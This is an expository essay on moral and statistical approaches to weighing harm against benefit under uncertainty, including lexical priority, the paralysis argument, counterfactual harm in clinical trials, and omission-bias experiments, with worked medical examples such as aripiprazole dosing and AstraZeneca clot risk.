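Huemer argues that applying the threshold to the whole series of convictions would make criminal justice impossible in a large country. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was one in 100,000, a million convictions would almost certainly include an innocent person. If each juror instead kept a separate running total, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. With a limit of 5%, a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would have to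 be about 99% sure next time, while a new juror would need to be only 95% sure.

Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual instead of the total. Courts could then convict many people, as long as no particular defendant was too likely to be innocent. This fits the idea that the rule protects individuals, who can each object to what happens to them. But Huemer shows that such a limit can favour enormous crimes. Suppose a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it with a nuclear missile. Each city has a million innocent inhabitants. A limit of 10% per person forbids shooting the man but allows the missile strike, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying.

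Lee-Stronach and Martin Smith try to save lexical priority by letting people ignore very small risks. We could then give lives absolute priority over headaches and still drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite the small risk of killing someone on the way.

Ignoring small risks has the same problem as Beckers and colleagues' rounding of small probabilities, which is that we can divide any risk into smaller ones. In Smith's example, we may ignore risks below one in 5 million, and 10 pills in a pile of 10 million are poisoned. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular pill is one in 10 million, so if we list the pills separately, we have to ignore every possible outcome.

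Smith therefore suggests deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. If a sober driver in a working car killed someone on a short trip, we would want to know what went wrong. If someone picked a poisoned pill at random from a pile known to contain one, there would be nothing to explain. On this view, we may ignore the risk from driving but not the risk from the pills, even if we divide it into many smaller risks.

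Smith's proposal solves the problem of dividing risks, but it can favour the more dangerous option. Suppose the drive has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and only one of the 10 million pills is poisoned. The proposal allows us to drive to the pharmacy but not to give our friend a pill from the pile, although the drive is ten times as likely to kill. The friend would have good reason to prefer the pill, especially if they would be in the car too.

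The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes another approach, which caps the value of an act's good consequences. Suppose that saving lives counts as at most 1 unit of good, however many lives are saved, and that killing an innocent person counts as 10 units of harm. Then nobody may do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, but anyone may take a risk of up to 10% of killing one if doing so would save enough people.

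The ceiling on benefits also limits how often we can take such risks. A 9% risk counts as 0.9 units of harm, so the benefits can outweigh it once. Two such risks count as 1.8, but their combined benefits still cannot exceed 1. Someone who has already saved a great many lives this way is therefore not allowed to take the same risk again to save another group. This seems unfair to the second group, who need help just as much as the first.

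Huemer's solution is to give up lexical priority. If a harm that is sure to happen gives us a reason of strength W against an act, a probability p of that harm gives us a reason of strength p × W. Expected harm already works this way, with 1 + λ as the extra weight. Small risks then still count a little, and we need no threshold.

### The paralysis argument

Giving harm a finite weight still leaves a problem. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that even a modest preference for avoiding harm implies that we should do as little as possible.

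The argument starts from the fact that ordinary acts affect who is born. A trip to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which child is born. One trip may not change a conception directly, but it creates a significant risk of doing so. The new person will affect other people's lives, including the timing of other conceptions. American motorists have three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so roughly one motorist in 100 will be involved in a deadly crash. Over the centuries, one trip to the supermarket could cause a great many deaths and prevent about as many others.

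If harms and benefits have equal weight, these distant effects cancel out in expectation and we can ignore them when deciding whether to buy milk, but they don't cancel if harms have more weight. Suppose the trip eventually kills 1,000 people who would otherwise have lived and saves 1,000 others. With a λ of just 0.01, the harm outweighs the benefit by the equivalent of 10 lives, so buying milk would be permissible only if it did more good than saving 10 people.

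MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling a pair of magic dice. You win $1 for rolling them, but a low roll saves a stranger's life and a high roll kills one. Most people would refuse to play. (In their version, an average roll also kills, so ordinary dice would kill more often than they saved. A fair coin would make the same point without this flaw.)

They do not think that we should really sit still, and present the conclusion as a reason to doubt the premises. They also answer several objections:

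- **We cannot foresee these harms.** If we could ignore every harm below some level of probability, we could press a button that had a chance just below that level of killing a million people.
- **Other people's choices cause most of the harms.** An arms dealer who supplies a brutal dictator shares the blame for the killings, although other people carry them out.
- **The chain of causes is too long and complicated.** If you press a button on a mysterious machine with millions of parts, knowing that it will kill someone in the front row, you have still killed that person.
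- **Most of the victims would not have existed otherwise.** On the counterfactual account, an act cannot make someone worse off if they would never have existed without it. But many of the people whom the new drivers injure would have existed anyway, and MacAskill and Mogensen expect this to remain true for hundreds or thousands of years.

Staying at home also changes who is born, which is a more serious difficulty. On the measure that Richens and colleagues developed, going out does the extra harm if the default is staying at home, and the reverse is true if the default is going out as usual. A harm-averse person would then have to keep doing whatever the default was, much as the harm-averse player in the roulette example kept the gun they started with.

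To conclude that we should sit still, MacAskill and Mogensen therefore need to show that we merely allow the harms that follow from doing nothing. That is usually true, but they discuss an exception. An earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay where you are, you seem to kill that person. They are not certain why, and they are not totally confident that their argument requires us to keep still. If it does not, they think it probably requires something almost as bad, such as never making plans.

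Unruh (2023) replies in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* that if an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. A trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any particular future person as to kill them, so it raises nobody's risk and we may go. Gelman and Mikhaeil reasoned similarly about the two revolvers when they compared each player's chances of survival instead of asking who would have lived.

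MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a version of this reply and objected to it with a case adapted from Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance makes everyone safer. They think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. Unruh's principle appears to remove the special objection to buying it. That is a drawback, but a smaller one than having to stay at home for ever, and it is not obvious that people who would all be safer with the ambulance should have to do without it.

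A blog post, *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), describes another reply, from David O'Brien. It uses the doctrine of double effect, the view that harm we intend, as a goal or as a means, is harder to justify than harm we only foresee. Nobody who drives to the supermarket intends to cause deaths centuries later, so the stricter standard does not apply. But the post notes that the driver on the way to the beach does not intend to kill the person on the path either. Anyone who thinks that driver should stop needs a further reason.

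According to the post, we give extra weight to harms when we can picture the victim. This would explain why the person on the path seems so important and the future crash victims do not. But being able to picture someone is a poor reason to give their death more weight, so if this explanation is right, it also weakens the original judgement about the path.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. If an act aims to improve the distant future, for example by making human extinction less likely, its expected long-term benefits may outweigh its expected harms even when harm is given extra weight. But this justifies only acts that serve that aim, so people would have to devote their whole lives to future generations. Few defenders of a strict duty not to harm would accept that.

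### The answer depends on what counts as harm

Strict priority forbids chest compressions if component harms count, but permits them if only overall harm counts and the patient would certainly have died. A bystander is almost never certain of that. Suppose one patient in 1,000 would have recovered unhurt without help but gets a broken rib from the compressions. All the others would have died, and compressions revive one in ten of them. If a broken rib counts as a harm of 0.1, the expected overall harm is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, and the expected benefit is about 0.09, which is 900 times as large. Strict priority still forbids the compressions, even when only overall harm counts, because the expected harm is not zero.

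To permit the compressions when the outcome is uncertain, we have to say that an act harms someone only if it lowers their expected utility, judged beforehand. The table shows what strict priority implies under each definition of harm.

| What counts as harm | Compressions, if the patient would certainly have died | Compressions, if the patient might have recovered anyway | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
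| Any component harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ending up worse off overall | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Having a lower expected utility beforehand | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Under the last definition, strict priority makes no difference when an act affects only one person. It rules out acts that lower that person's expected utility and selects the act that raises it most, as maximizing expected utility would anyway.

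The rule still matters when an act affects several people. It forbids a rescuer from knocking over a passer-by and breaking her rib on the way to save a stranger's life. It also forbids driving to the pharmacy for a friend, because the drive slightly endangers pedestrians who gain nothing from it. Anyone who gives strict priority to avoiding harm to others therefore still faces the problem of risk.

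### Positions in between

The simplest compromise is a finite λ, but no single value works in all the cases above if we measure harm by who ends up worse off. Permitting Treatment 2 requires a λ below 3, and protecting Billy from the surgeons requires one above 4.

Judging harm beforehand removes this conflict. Treatment 2 raises every patient's chance of survival, so it does no harm and is permissible at any λ. Setting λ between 4 and 9 then rules out the driver's action on the path and harming Billy, but still allows the rescuer to break the passer-by's rib, because the stranger's life is worth ten times as much as the rib.

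This works only while Billy's organs could save just a few people. If they could save ten, killing him would also do ten times as much good as harm, so any λ that let the rescuer break the passer-by's rib would let the surgeons kill Billy. To treat the two acts differently, we have to consider something other than the ratio of benefit to harm.

We could give priority only to avoiding grave harms, which would protect Billy and permit the broken rib. But almost everything we do carries some risk of death, so an absolute priority would again rule out the drive to the pharmacy. Setting a higher λ for deaths than for fractures avoids this, because very small risks of death would still have very little weight.

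Another option is to give priority only to avoiding intended harm. The surgeons intend to kill Billy as a means of getting his organs, but the rescuer does not need the passer-by to fall over. The rule also permits Treatment 2, because the doctor does not intend the allergic reactions. However, a surgeon who removes an appendix intends to cut the patient open, so the rule would forbid the operation unless it made an exception for component harms that leave the patient better off.

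Huemer adds that looking at intentions does not remove uncertainty. Even if we may intentionally harm attackers but never innocent people, we still have to decide how sure we must be that someone is an attacker. This raises the same three options as the criminal trial.

Shiffrin's exemption for harms that prevent a greater harm to the same person deals with the appendix case more directly. It also permits chest compressions and, if we judge by each patient's chances beforehand, Treatment 2. It does not permit killing Billy, because the surgeons would not be saving him. But it also doesn't permit the rescuer to break the passer-by's rib, so we need a finite weight, or some other exception, for small harms to one person that prevent much larger harms to another.

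Consent is the most useful exception in medicine. DeGrazia and Millum note that clinical care and research often involve harms the patient has agreed to, as well as minor harms that prevent worse ones. A conscious patient can decide whether to take Treatment 2, and people may reasonably differ. Someone who thinks dying from the drug would be especially terrible can refuse it and accept a lower chance of survival. The doctor then uses the patient's λ instead of imposing one on everybody.

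If the patient is unconscious, a bystander can presume consent to a broken rib. Public policies are harder, because a government that approves a vaccine or sets a speed limit cannot get everyone's agreement. It has to decide how much weight to give the people who would object, and giving them infinite weight would stop it from approving almost anything.

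## What trials and population data can show

Before a government approves a new drug, it usually wants to see a randomized trial. The researchers decide by chance who gets the drug, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average. The survival rate in the untreated group is then a good estimate of how the treated group would have done without the drug. But researchers see how each patient does either with the drug or without it, never both, so they cannot tell whether a treated patient who died would otherwise have lived.

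### Limits on the number harmed

Treatment 1 and Treatment 2 both raise survival from 50% to 80%, but Treatment 1 never kills anyone, while Treatment 2 kills patients who have an undetectable allergy. Suppose a trial of one of them finds exactly these rates. Let x be the number of patients in every 100 who die with the treatment but would have lived without it.

| Out of 100 patients | Would live untreated | Would die untreated | Total |
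|---|---|---|---|
| Live if treated | 50 − x | 30 + x | 80 |
| Die if treated | x | 20 − x | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The trial gives only the totals. No entry can be negative, so x can be anything from 0 to 20. x is 0 for Treatment 1 and 10 for Treatment 2, and both values fit the trial, so we cannot tell the two treatments apart from survival rates alone. A larger trial would make the totals more precise but leave x just as uncertain.

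For any pair of survival rates, the upper limit is the smaller of the share who would live untreated and the share who would die if treated. The lower limit is the amount by which treatment lowers the survival rate, or zero if it doesn't.

These limits are equal only if one of the survival rates is 0% or 100%. For example, if nobody survived a cardiac arrest without chest compressions, the compressions could not kill anyone who would otherwise have lived. Dawid and Senn (2023) call such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*.

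We can sometimes make a decision without knowing x. The table shows that the treatment saves 30 + x patients and harms x, so someone with a harm aversion of λ should accept it if 30 is greater than λx. Since x is at most 20, anyone with a λ below 1.5 should accept the treatment whatever x is. This includes someone who counts each harm double, which is a λ of 1. Someone with a λ of 2 would need to know whether x is below 15.

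### Using what we know about patients

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) narrows the limits by calculating them separately for patients with different characteristics and then averaging. Suppose half the patients in the trial have a mild form of the disease and half have a severe form.

| | Survival if untreated | Survival if treated | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 90% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
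| Severe disease | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| All patients | 50% | 80% | 5% | 15% |

The overall survival rates are the same as before, but the share harmed now has to be between 5% and 15%. This rules out Treatment 1, which harms nobody.

The same figures show that patients with mild disease should not have the treatment. If doctors treat only the severe cases, 85% of all patients survive. Anywhere from none to 10% of patients could still do better with the opposite decision. Kallus proves that if every recognizable group gets the option with the better average result, the data can never show that this policy harms anyone. The lower limit on harm is above zero only when some recognizable group does worse on average, which we could have found by comparing averages.

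The limits narrow more when the characteristics predict the outcome better. In a simulation, the limits shrank from 0–50% when the characteristics were uninformative to exactly 25% when they were fully informative.

Kallus's real data come from a French experiment that offered job seekers standard help, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private company. Kallus looked at who had a job within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the average employment rate, so a government might reasonably make that change to save money. Without information about the job seekers, the lower limit on the share harmed by the change was zero. Using characteristics that the experimenters had recorded beforehand raised that limit above zero, even after allowing for statistical error. The same was true of moving people from standard help to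 either kind of counselling.

So some job seekers would have missed out on a job because of a programme that was better on average. However, the characteristics were not very informative, and the limits stayed wide. Kallus also warns that the results apply only to people like those in the study, and that we still cannot identify the individuals who lost out. The groups whose average result got worse are a sensible place to start looking.

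### The dispute in personalized medicine

The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl think doctors should consider the probabilities of benefit and harm separately. In Dawid and Senn's account of this view, doctors would ideally treat only patients who will recover because of the treatment. Treating someone who would have the same outcome anyway is wasteful, and treating someone who would recover only if left alone is harmful. Nobody knows in advance which group a patient belongs to, so Mueller and Pearl use the probabilities of benefit and harm instead.

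The statisticians Dawid and Senn reply that doctors should consider only average outcomes. For a patient who will either recover or not, this means treating if treatment raises the chance of recovery.

The two approaches agree if harm and benefit have equal weight. Richens and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the difference in recovery rates equals the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm, so a treatment raises the recovery rate exactly when it is more likely to benefit a patient than to harm one.

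Mueller and Pearl do not state an explicit rule, but Beckers and colleagues, following Dawid and Senn, read them as giving harm extra weight. On this reading, a doctor would treat only if the probability of benefit is more than (1 + λ) times the probability of harm, where λ is the extra weight. Richens and colleagues' rule is the same when the default action is no treatment.

Whenever this rule and Dawid and Senn's lead to different decisions, this one withholds a treatment that would have increased the number of recoveries. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) likewise argue in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* that if the outcome is death, a policy that gives harm extra weight will generally lead to more deaths.

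The arithmetic is right, but trial data cannot settle whether only the number of recoveries matters, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Does looking for harm reveal anything new?

Mueller and Pearl make a more practical argument that their approach can detect harm that a trial misses. They combine trials with observational data, meaning records of what happens when patients and doctors choose treatments.

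Suppose a trial finds that 49% of treated patients recover, compared with 21% of untreated patients. Outside the trial, 70 patients in 100 choose the drug and 49 of them recover, while 30 decline it and 21 of them recover. The trial implies that if everyone took the drug, 49 in 100 would recover. The people who choose it already account for all 49, so none of those who decline it would recover if they took it. If no one took the drug, 21 in 100 would recover. The people who decline it already account for all 21, so none of those who choose it would recover without it. Giving everyone the drug would therefore harm exactly 21 people in 100, those who decline it and recover, although the trial alone makes the drug look good.

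Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, object that this kind of comparison is unfair because only one side gets to use the observational data. If we use the same data to compare averages, people who would decline the drug have a 70% chance of recovery without it and no chance with it, so they should not take it. If everyone gets what they would choose, 70 in 100 recover instead of 49.

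Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether the data reveal any harm. This is a strong reply to the claim that doctors need counterfactuals to detect harmful treatments, but it leaves open how much weight a doctor should give to possible harm that the data cannot confirm.

Combining the two kinds of data also requires that patients in the trial resemble those outside it, and that patients outside it received the treatment they or their doctors wanted. Dawid and Senn think the conditions for the whole approach will almost never hold in practice.

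### Deciding without knowing the harm

In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) argue that the rule is useful even when we cannot measure harm. They point out that to justify a treatment, we only need to know that the harm is below some level.

They use the same trial, with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, but different observational data. Of every 100 patients, 70 choose the treatment and 28 of them recover, while 30 decline it and 14 of them recover. Combined with the trial, these figures give the following recovery rates.

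| | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated | Most who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 who choose treatment | 40% | 10% | 7 |
| 30 who decline it | 70% | 47% | 9 |

At most 16 patients in 100 could therefore be harmed, compared with 21 if we had only the trial. Dawid and Senn use a λ of 2 in their discussion. Because treatment raises the recovery rate by 28 percentage points, a doctor with that λ needs fewer than 14 patients in 100 to be harmed, and neither limit is low enough to establish this.

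Watson and Beckers bring the maximum harm below 14%, to 11.5%, by assuming that treatment does not lower any patient's chance of recovery. Under this assumption, treatment is acceptable for any λ up to 2.44.

Some harm remains under this assumption because Watson and Beckers's models leave outcomes partly to chance. A patient can be unlucky with the treatment, like the players whom the safer gun kills in Russian roulette. Someone who agrees with Gelman and Mikhaeil that a better chance cannot be a harm should accept the treatment at any λ. For anyone else, the assumption is useful but hard to check, because the data can contradict it but not confirm it.

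Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang suggest another way to choose a policy in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2024). They use asymmetric utilities, which count killing a patient who would have lived as worse than failing to save one who could have been saved. The data cannot determine the expected value of such utilities, so they look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to an alternative policy.

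We can apply this idea to the trial in which survival rises from 50% to 80%. When λ is 2, treating is at worst 10 units worse than not treating, which happens when treatment harms 20 patients in 100. Not treating is at worst 30 units worse than treating, which happens when treatment harms nobody, so we should treat. The two worst cases are equal when λ is 3, and if λ is higher, we should not treat.

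This is the same threshold as for Treatment 2, because the method in effect assumes a harm halfway between the limits, which is 10%. For Treatment 1, the doctor would be withholding a completely harmless drug. This is a serious drawback of caution, and it comes from a lack of information rather than any evidence of harm.

Ben-Michael and his coauthors apply their method to right heart catheterization, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart to measure the pressure there. The procedure is a good test case because it helps doctors choose a treatment but can itself cause injury. An influential 1996 study found that critically ill patients who had the procedure were more likely to die within 30 days, even after adjusting for how ill they were. The decision to use it still depends on a value for the asymmetry, which survival data cannot provide.

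### A lower dose of aripiprazole

Survival is a yes-or-no outcome, but many treatments change the severity of an illness by varying amounts. Richens and colleagues applied their measure of harm to the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They reported that a dose slightly below the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%.

They took their model from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five randomized trials in patients with schizoaffective disorder. The trials measured symptoms on a scale from 30 to 210 points. The estimated benefit over a placebo rose with the dose to a maximum of 10.4 points at 19.3 mg a day, and higher doses brought no substantial further change. The curve is quite flat near the top, so about 10.4 mg a day was enough for 80% of the maximum effect.

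Richens and colleagues used a dose of zero as the default action, so the drug harms a patient if their symptoms are worse than they would have been without it. With a λ of 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 mg to 17.3 mg. The 90% reduction in harm requires a dose of about 16.3 mg.

The percentages don't show how small the harm is in their model. With their listed coefficients, the expected harm is about 0.005 points at 19.3 mg and 0.0005 points at 16.3 mg. The lower dose reduces average improvement by about 0.2 points to avoid less than 0.005 points of expected harm, which is why λ has to be so large to change the dose much.

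Even these small figures depend on assumptions about how individual patients respond. Crippa and Orsini had only the average results of each trial, and their coefficients vary between trials. Richens and colleagues treat that variation as variation between patients. They also assume that all other influences on a patient's symptoms have the same effect at every dose, so these influences cancel out when they compare the same patient on and off the drug.

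The opposite assumption shows how much this matters. Within each group in the trials, the standard deviation of patients' changes in symptoms was between 18 and 29 points. Suppose it is 25 and the variation is independent between doses, as if each patient drew a new random number for each dose. The average results are unchanged, but the expected harm at 19.3 mg rises from 0.005 points to about 9.6, and lowering the dose to 16.3 mg increases it very slightly.

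Complete independence is implausible, since a patient who would do well on a placebo would probably also do well on the drug. But the trials' averages fit both assumptions equally well. The claim that a lower dose cuts harm by 90% therefore comes from the model, and the trials provide almost no evidence for it.

The study also leaves out side effects, which are component harms that a patient can suffer even if their symptoms improve. They are the usual reason for prescribing less of a drug. Crippa and Orsini mention that doctors often want a dose that is nearly as effective as the best one but has fewer side effects. For that purpose, the flat top of the average curve is a good argument for a lower dose, even without estimating what would have happened to each patient.

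### A cautious policy for HIV treatment

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to treatments that doctors adjust over time. Reinforcement learning trains a computer to choose the series of actions that leads to the best total result. Jingyi Li, Peng Wu and Chengchun Shi add a penalty for harm.

In one example, four imaginary patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the decisions leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

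The method first estimates the probability that each action leaves a patient worse off than a reference action would have, and subtracts a multiple of this probability from the outcome. It then learns which actions give the highest total of these adjusted outcomes.

The estimate depends on the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two actions, which no one can determine from data. The researchers choose a value for this correlation and recommend trying several.

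In simulations with 1,000 patients and 20 stages, the cautious policy caused the least harm of the policies the researchers compared and had the second-best outcomes. They had written the equations that generated these patients, so they could calculate what would have happened under every action.

They then used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, which a computer generated to resemble real ones. The records have monthly measurements over five years and four possible drug combinations. The table shows the results with an assumed correlation of zero.

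| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Best outcome, ignoring harm | 6.06 | 27% |
| Cautious, penalty of 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| Cautious, penalty of 5 | 5.11 | 8% |
| Cautious, penalty of 7 | 5.10 | 7% |

With a penalty of 5, the harm rate falls by 70% and the average outcome by 16%. The researchers call the outcome comparable, but a doctor might disagree. Choosing treatments without regard to harm also gives better results than past treatment on both measures, so most of the improvement over past practice does not require a penalty.

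The harm rates are less reliable than the outcomes. When the researchers changed the assumed correlation to 0.5 or 1, the harm rate of the policy that ignores harm stayed at exactly 26.8%, and the rate for past treatment also stayed the same. Their formula makes the probability of harm depend on the correlation, so both rates should normally have changed. The comparison therefore gives little idea of how sensitive the results are to the correlation, which nobody can measure.

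The penalty in these results is also based on the harm rate. The size of the losses would be a better basis, as the circle of tuberculosis treatments showed.

### When doctors can recognize the harm

Sometimes we can identify the people whom a treatment harmed. In early 2021, doctors in several European countries found blood clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, in some people who had recently received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. These patients also had low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, and many had antibodies that activate platelets. This combination is so rare in other people that doctors could be fairly confident the vaccine had caused it.

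A formula that Watson and Beckers use for the effects of a treatment explains why. If a condition affects a share r₁ of vaccinated people and a smaller share r₀ of otherwise similar unvaccinated people, the vaccine caused at least (r₁ − r₀) / r₁ of the cases among the vaccinated. For a condition that affects 4 in a million vaccinated people and 1 in 10 million unvaccinated people, this lower limit is 97.5%. For a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%, it is only a third. For deaths after Treatment 2, it is zero, because treated patients die less often than untreated ones.

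By the end of March 2021, the British medicines regulator had received 79 reports of these clots, 19 of them fatal. About 20 million doses had been given, so the rate was about four reported cases per million doses. At that rate, the expected number of cases in a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people is 0.08. Such a trial would almost certainly have had no cases, and the problem was found only through reports from a whole population.

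On April 7, British officials presented a comparison of harms and benefits by age, prepared by the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at the University of Cambridge. The table shows the comparison's figures per 100,000 people at a low infection rate. The last column gives the λ at which harm and benefit balance, assuming a clot is as bad as an admission to intensive care.

| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented in 16 weeks | Clots caused | Break-even λ |
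|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Below 0 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 25 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 70 |

The vaccine was worthwhile for people in their sixties, even those extremely averse to harm. For people in their twenties, it did more harm than good on these figures, even if harm and benefit were weighted equally. But at a medium infection rate, it prevented 2.2 admissions in that group, twice the number of clots it caused. The comparison left out milder illness, protection for other people and any benefit after 16 weeks, so it probably understated the case for vaccination.

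Doctors could identify the patients who had clots but, as in any trial, they could not identify the people who had benefited, in this case those whom the vaccine had kept out of intensive care. This makes it easy to give the clots too much weight, and a table that counts both groups in the same units helps correct this.

Regulators drew different conclusions from similar evidence. On the same day, Britain's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy adults under 30 should preferably have a different vaccine, and in May they raised the age to 40. The European Medicines Agency decided that the benefits outweighed the risks for adults overall. It listed the clots as a very rare side effect and set no age limit. Denmark stopped using the vaccine altogether a week later.

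Britain and Denmark both had other vaccines that protected people without causing these clots, so the realistic alternative for a 35-year-old was a different vaccine, perhaps after a short wait. Even someone with a λ of zero could prefer that, so these decisions do not show that either country gave harm an especially large weight. In a country with no other vaccine, the alternative was to remain unvaccinated, and the same 35-year-old would have needed a λ above 2.4 to refuse.

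## Experiments on how people and language models trade harm against benefit

Someone who refuses the only available vaccine may be averse to harm, but could also have other reasons. Psychologists have studied this kind of refusal since 1990, when Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron began asking people about vaccines that can kill. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, report that people in these studies clearly preferred not vaccinating, even when this was at least as likely to end badly as vaccinating.

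Ritov and Baron explained the result by omission bias, a preference for harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. On their account, parents think it is less immoral to risk a child's death from flu than from a side effect of the vaccine. A later study by other researchers found the same pattern in real vaccination decisions.

Some studies of this kind ask people to balance the risks numerically, and we can convert their answers into a measure of harm aversion, λ. Suppose a flu will kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents all these deaths but kills a few other children. Someone with harm aversion λ finds vaccination acceptable if its benefit is greater than (1 + λ) times its harm, so we can calculate their λ from the largest number of vaccine deaths they would accept.

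| Most vaccine deaths accepted to prevent 10 flu deaths | Implied λ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 0 | No finite value |

The last row is lexical priority. Someone who gives that answer may hold it as a principle, or may just have refused to do the calculation. Critics of the vaccination studies, especially Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb, argued that asking people whether they would vaccinate would be simpler and more accurate. They also thought vaccination was a poor test of a general bias because people have fixed beliefs about matters of life and death.

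The conversion also assumes that people refuse the vaccine because they are averse to harm. Yet some parents refuse it even though the risk and the benefit fall on the same child, and refusing raises that child's risk of death in this example. If an act harms someone only when it lowers their chances, judged beforehand, the vaccine harms nobody, and no value of λ could justify refusing it. Parents who refuse must be giving extra weight to deaths the vaccine would cause, or to their own responsibility for them.

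### Recommending the dressing or saying nothing

Jamison and colleagues repeated a 1991 experiment by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron that did not involve vaccines or probabilities. In the original, each participant read every version of a story, and comparing the versions might have prompted them to treat acts and omissions differently. Jamison and colleagues showed each of their 313 American participants only one version of each story.

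In one story, John is about to play a tennis final against Ivan, a much better player. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the restaurant's house dressing contains it. In some versions, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. Ivan gets a stomach ache in every version. In the second story, a woman who witnessed a car crash wants to protect the driver who caused it, so she either blames the other driver or keeps quiet.

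Participants rated the harmful acts as more immoral than the harmful omissions, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant who read about an act would judge it more harshly than one who read about an omission in about 63% of pairings, and less harshly in about 37%. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

This is good evidence that omission bias does not depend on seeing the versions side by side. We cannot estimate λ from it, because nobody in these stories has to weigh the victim's injury against a benefit to the victim. The acts also involve deception (John tricks Ivan into eating the dressing, and the witness lies to the police), so participants may have condemned the dishonesty as well as the harm. They also rated the acts as more intentional than the omissions and as more of a cause of the outcome.

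Jamison and colleagues found that participants attributed slightly more regret to the characters who did nothing than to those who acted, by 0.19 to 0.26 standard deviations. A common explanation for omission bias assumes the opposite, that people expect to regret a bad outcome more if they caused it by acting.

The two formal measures give different results for John's silence. If saying nothing is the default action, his silence does no harm. If the default is a level of well-being at which Ivan has no stomach ache, silence does as much harm as recommending the dressing, because John could have warned him. The experiment does not show which measure matches people's idea of harm, because participants rated how immoral John was, and someone can think two acts are equally harmful but not equally wrong.

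### Harming oneself and harming strangers

In 2014, Molly Crockett and colleagues measured how much money people would accept in exchange for electric shocks. The person choosing always received the money, but the shocks went to them in some trials and to a stranger in others. People gave up more money to spare the stranger a shock than to spare themselves one.

People who accept shocks for money they keep receive both the harm and the benefit, so the result fits the idea that people give less weight to a harm when its victim also gains from it. But these people have also consented to the trade, while the stranger has no say in it. Separating the two explanations would require trials in which the stranger received both the shocks and the money. Such trials would be a laboratory version of Shiffrin's case of the falling gold, without the risk of death.

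In other experiments in the 1990s, Baron found that people were reluctant to harm one group to help another, even when the benefit was larger than the harm. A positive λ would explain this, but so would Hansson's individualist test, because the group that loses gets nothing in return. We could distinguish the two explanations with a policy that gives the same group both the harm and the larger benefit. The individualist test would permit this policy, but a large enough λ could still rule it out if we counted the harm separately from the benefit.

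### When the baseline moves

Any estimate of harm aversion also depends on what people compare an outcome with. Beckers and colleagues think people's default utility changes with the situation, and cite a gambling experiment as evidence.

In *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference* (2016), Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues asked 21 people to choose repeatedly between a certain sum of money and an even chance of double that sum or nothing. The certain sum was between £1 and £5 in low-value rounds and between £2 and £6 in high-value rounds. Participants saw the range before each set of rounds began.

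On average, people gambled equally often in the low-value and high-value rounds. A difference appeared only when the researchers accounted for individual preferences. People who preferred to gamble on larger sums gambled more on a given sum in the low-value rounds, where it was relatively large, while those who preferred to gamble on smaller sums did so more in the high-value rounds, where it was relatively small. Rigoli and colleagues concluded that the same sum is worth more to people when the other sums on offer are lower.

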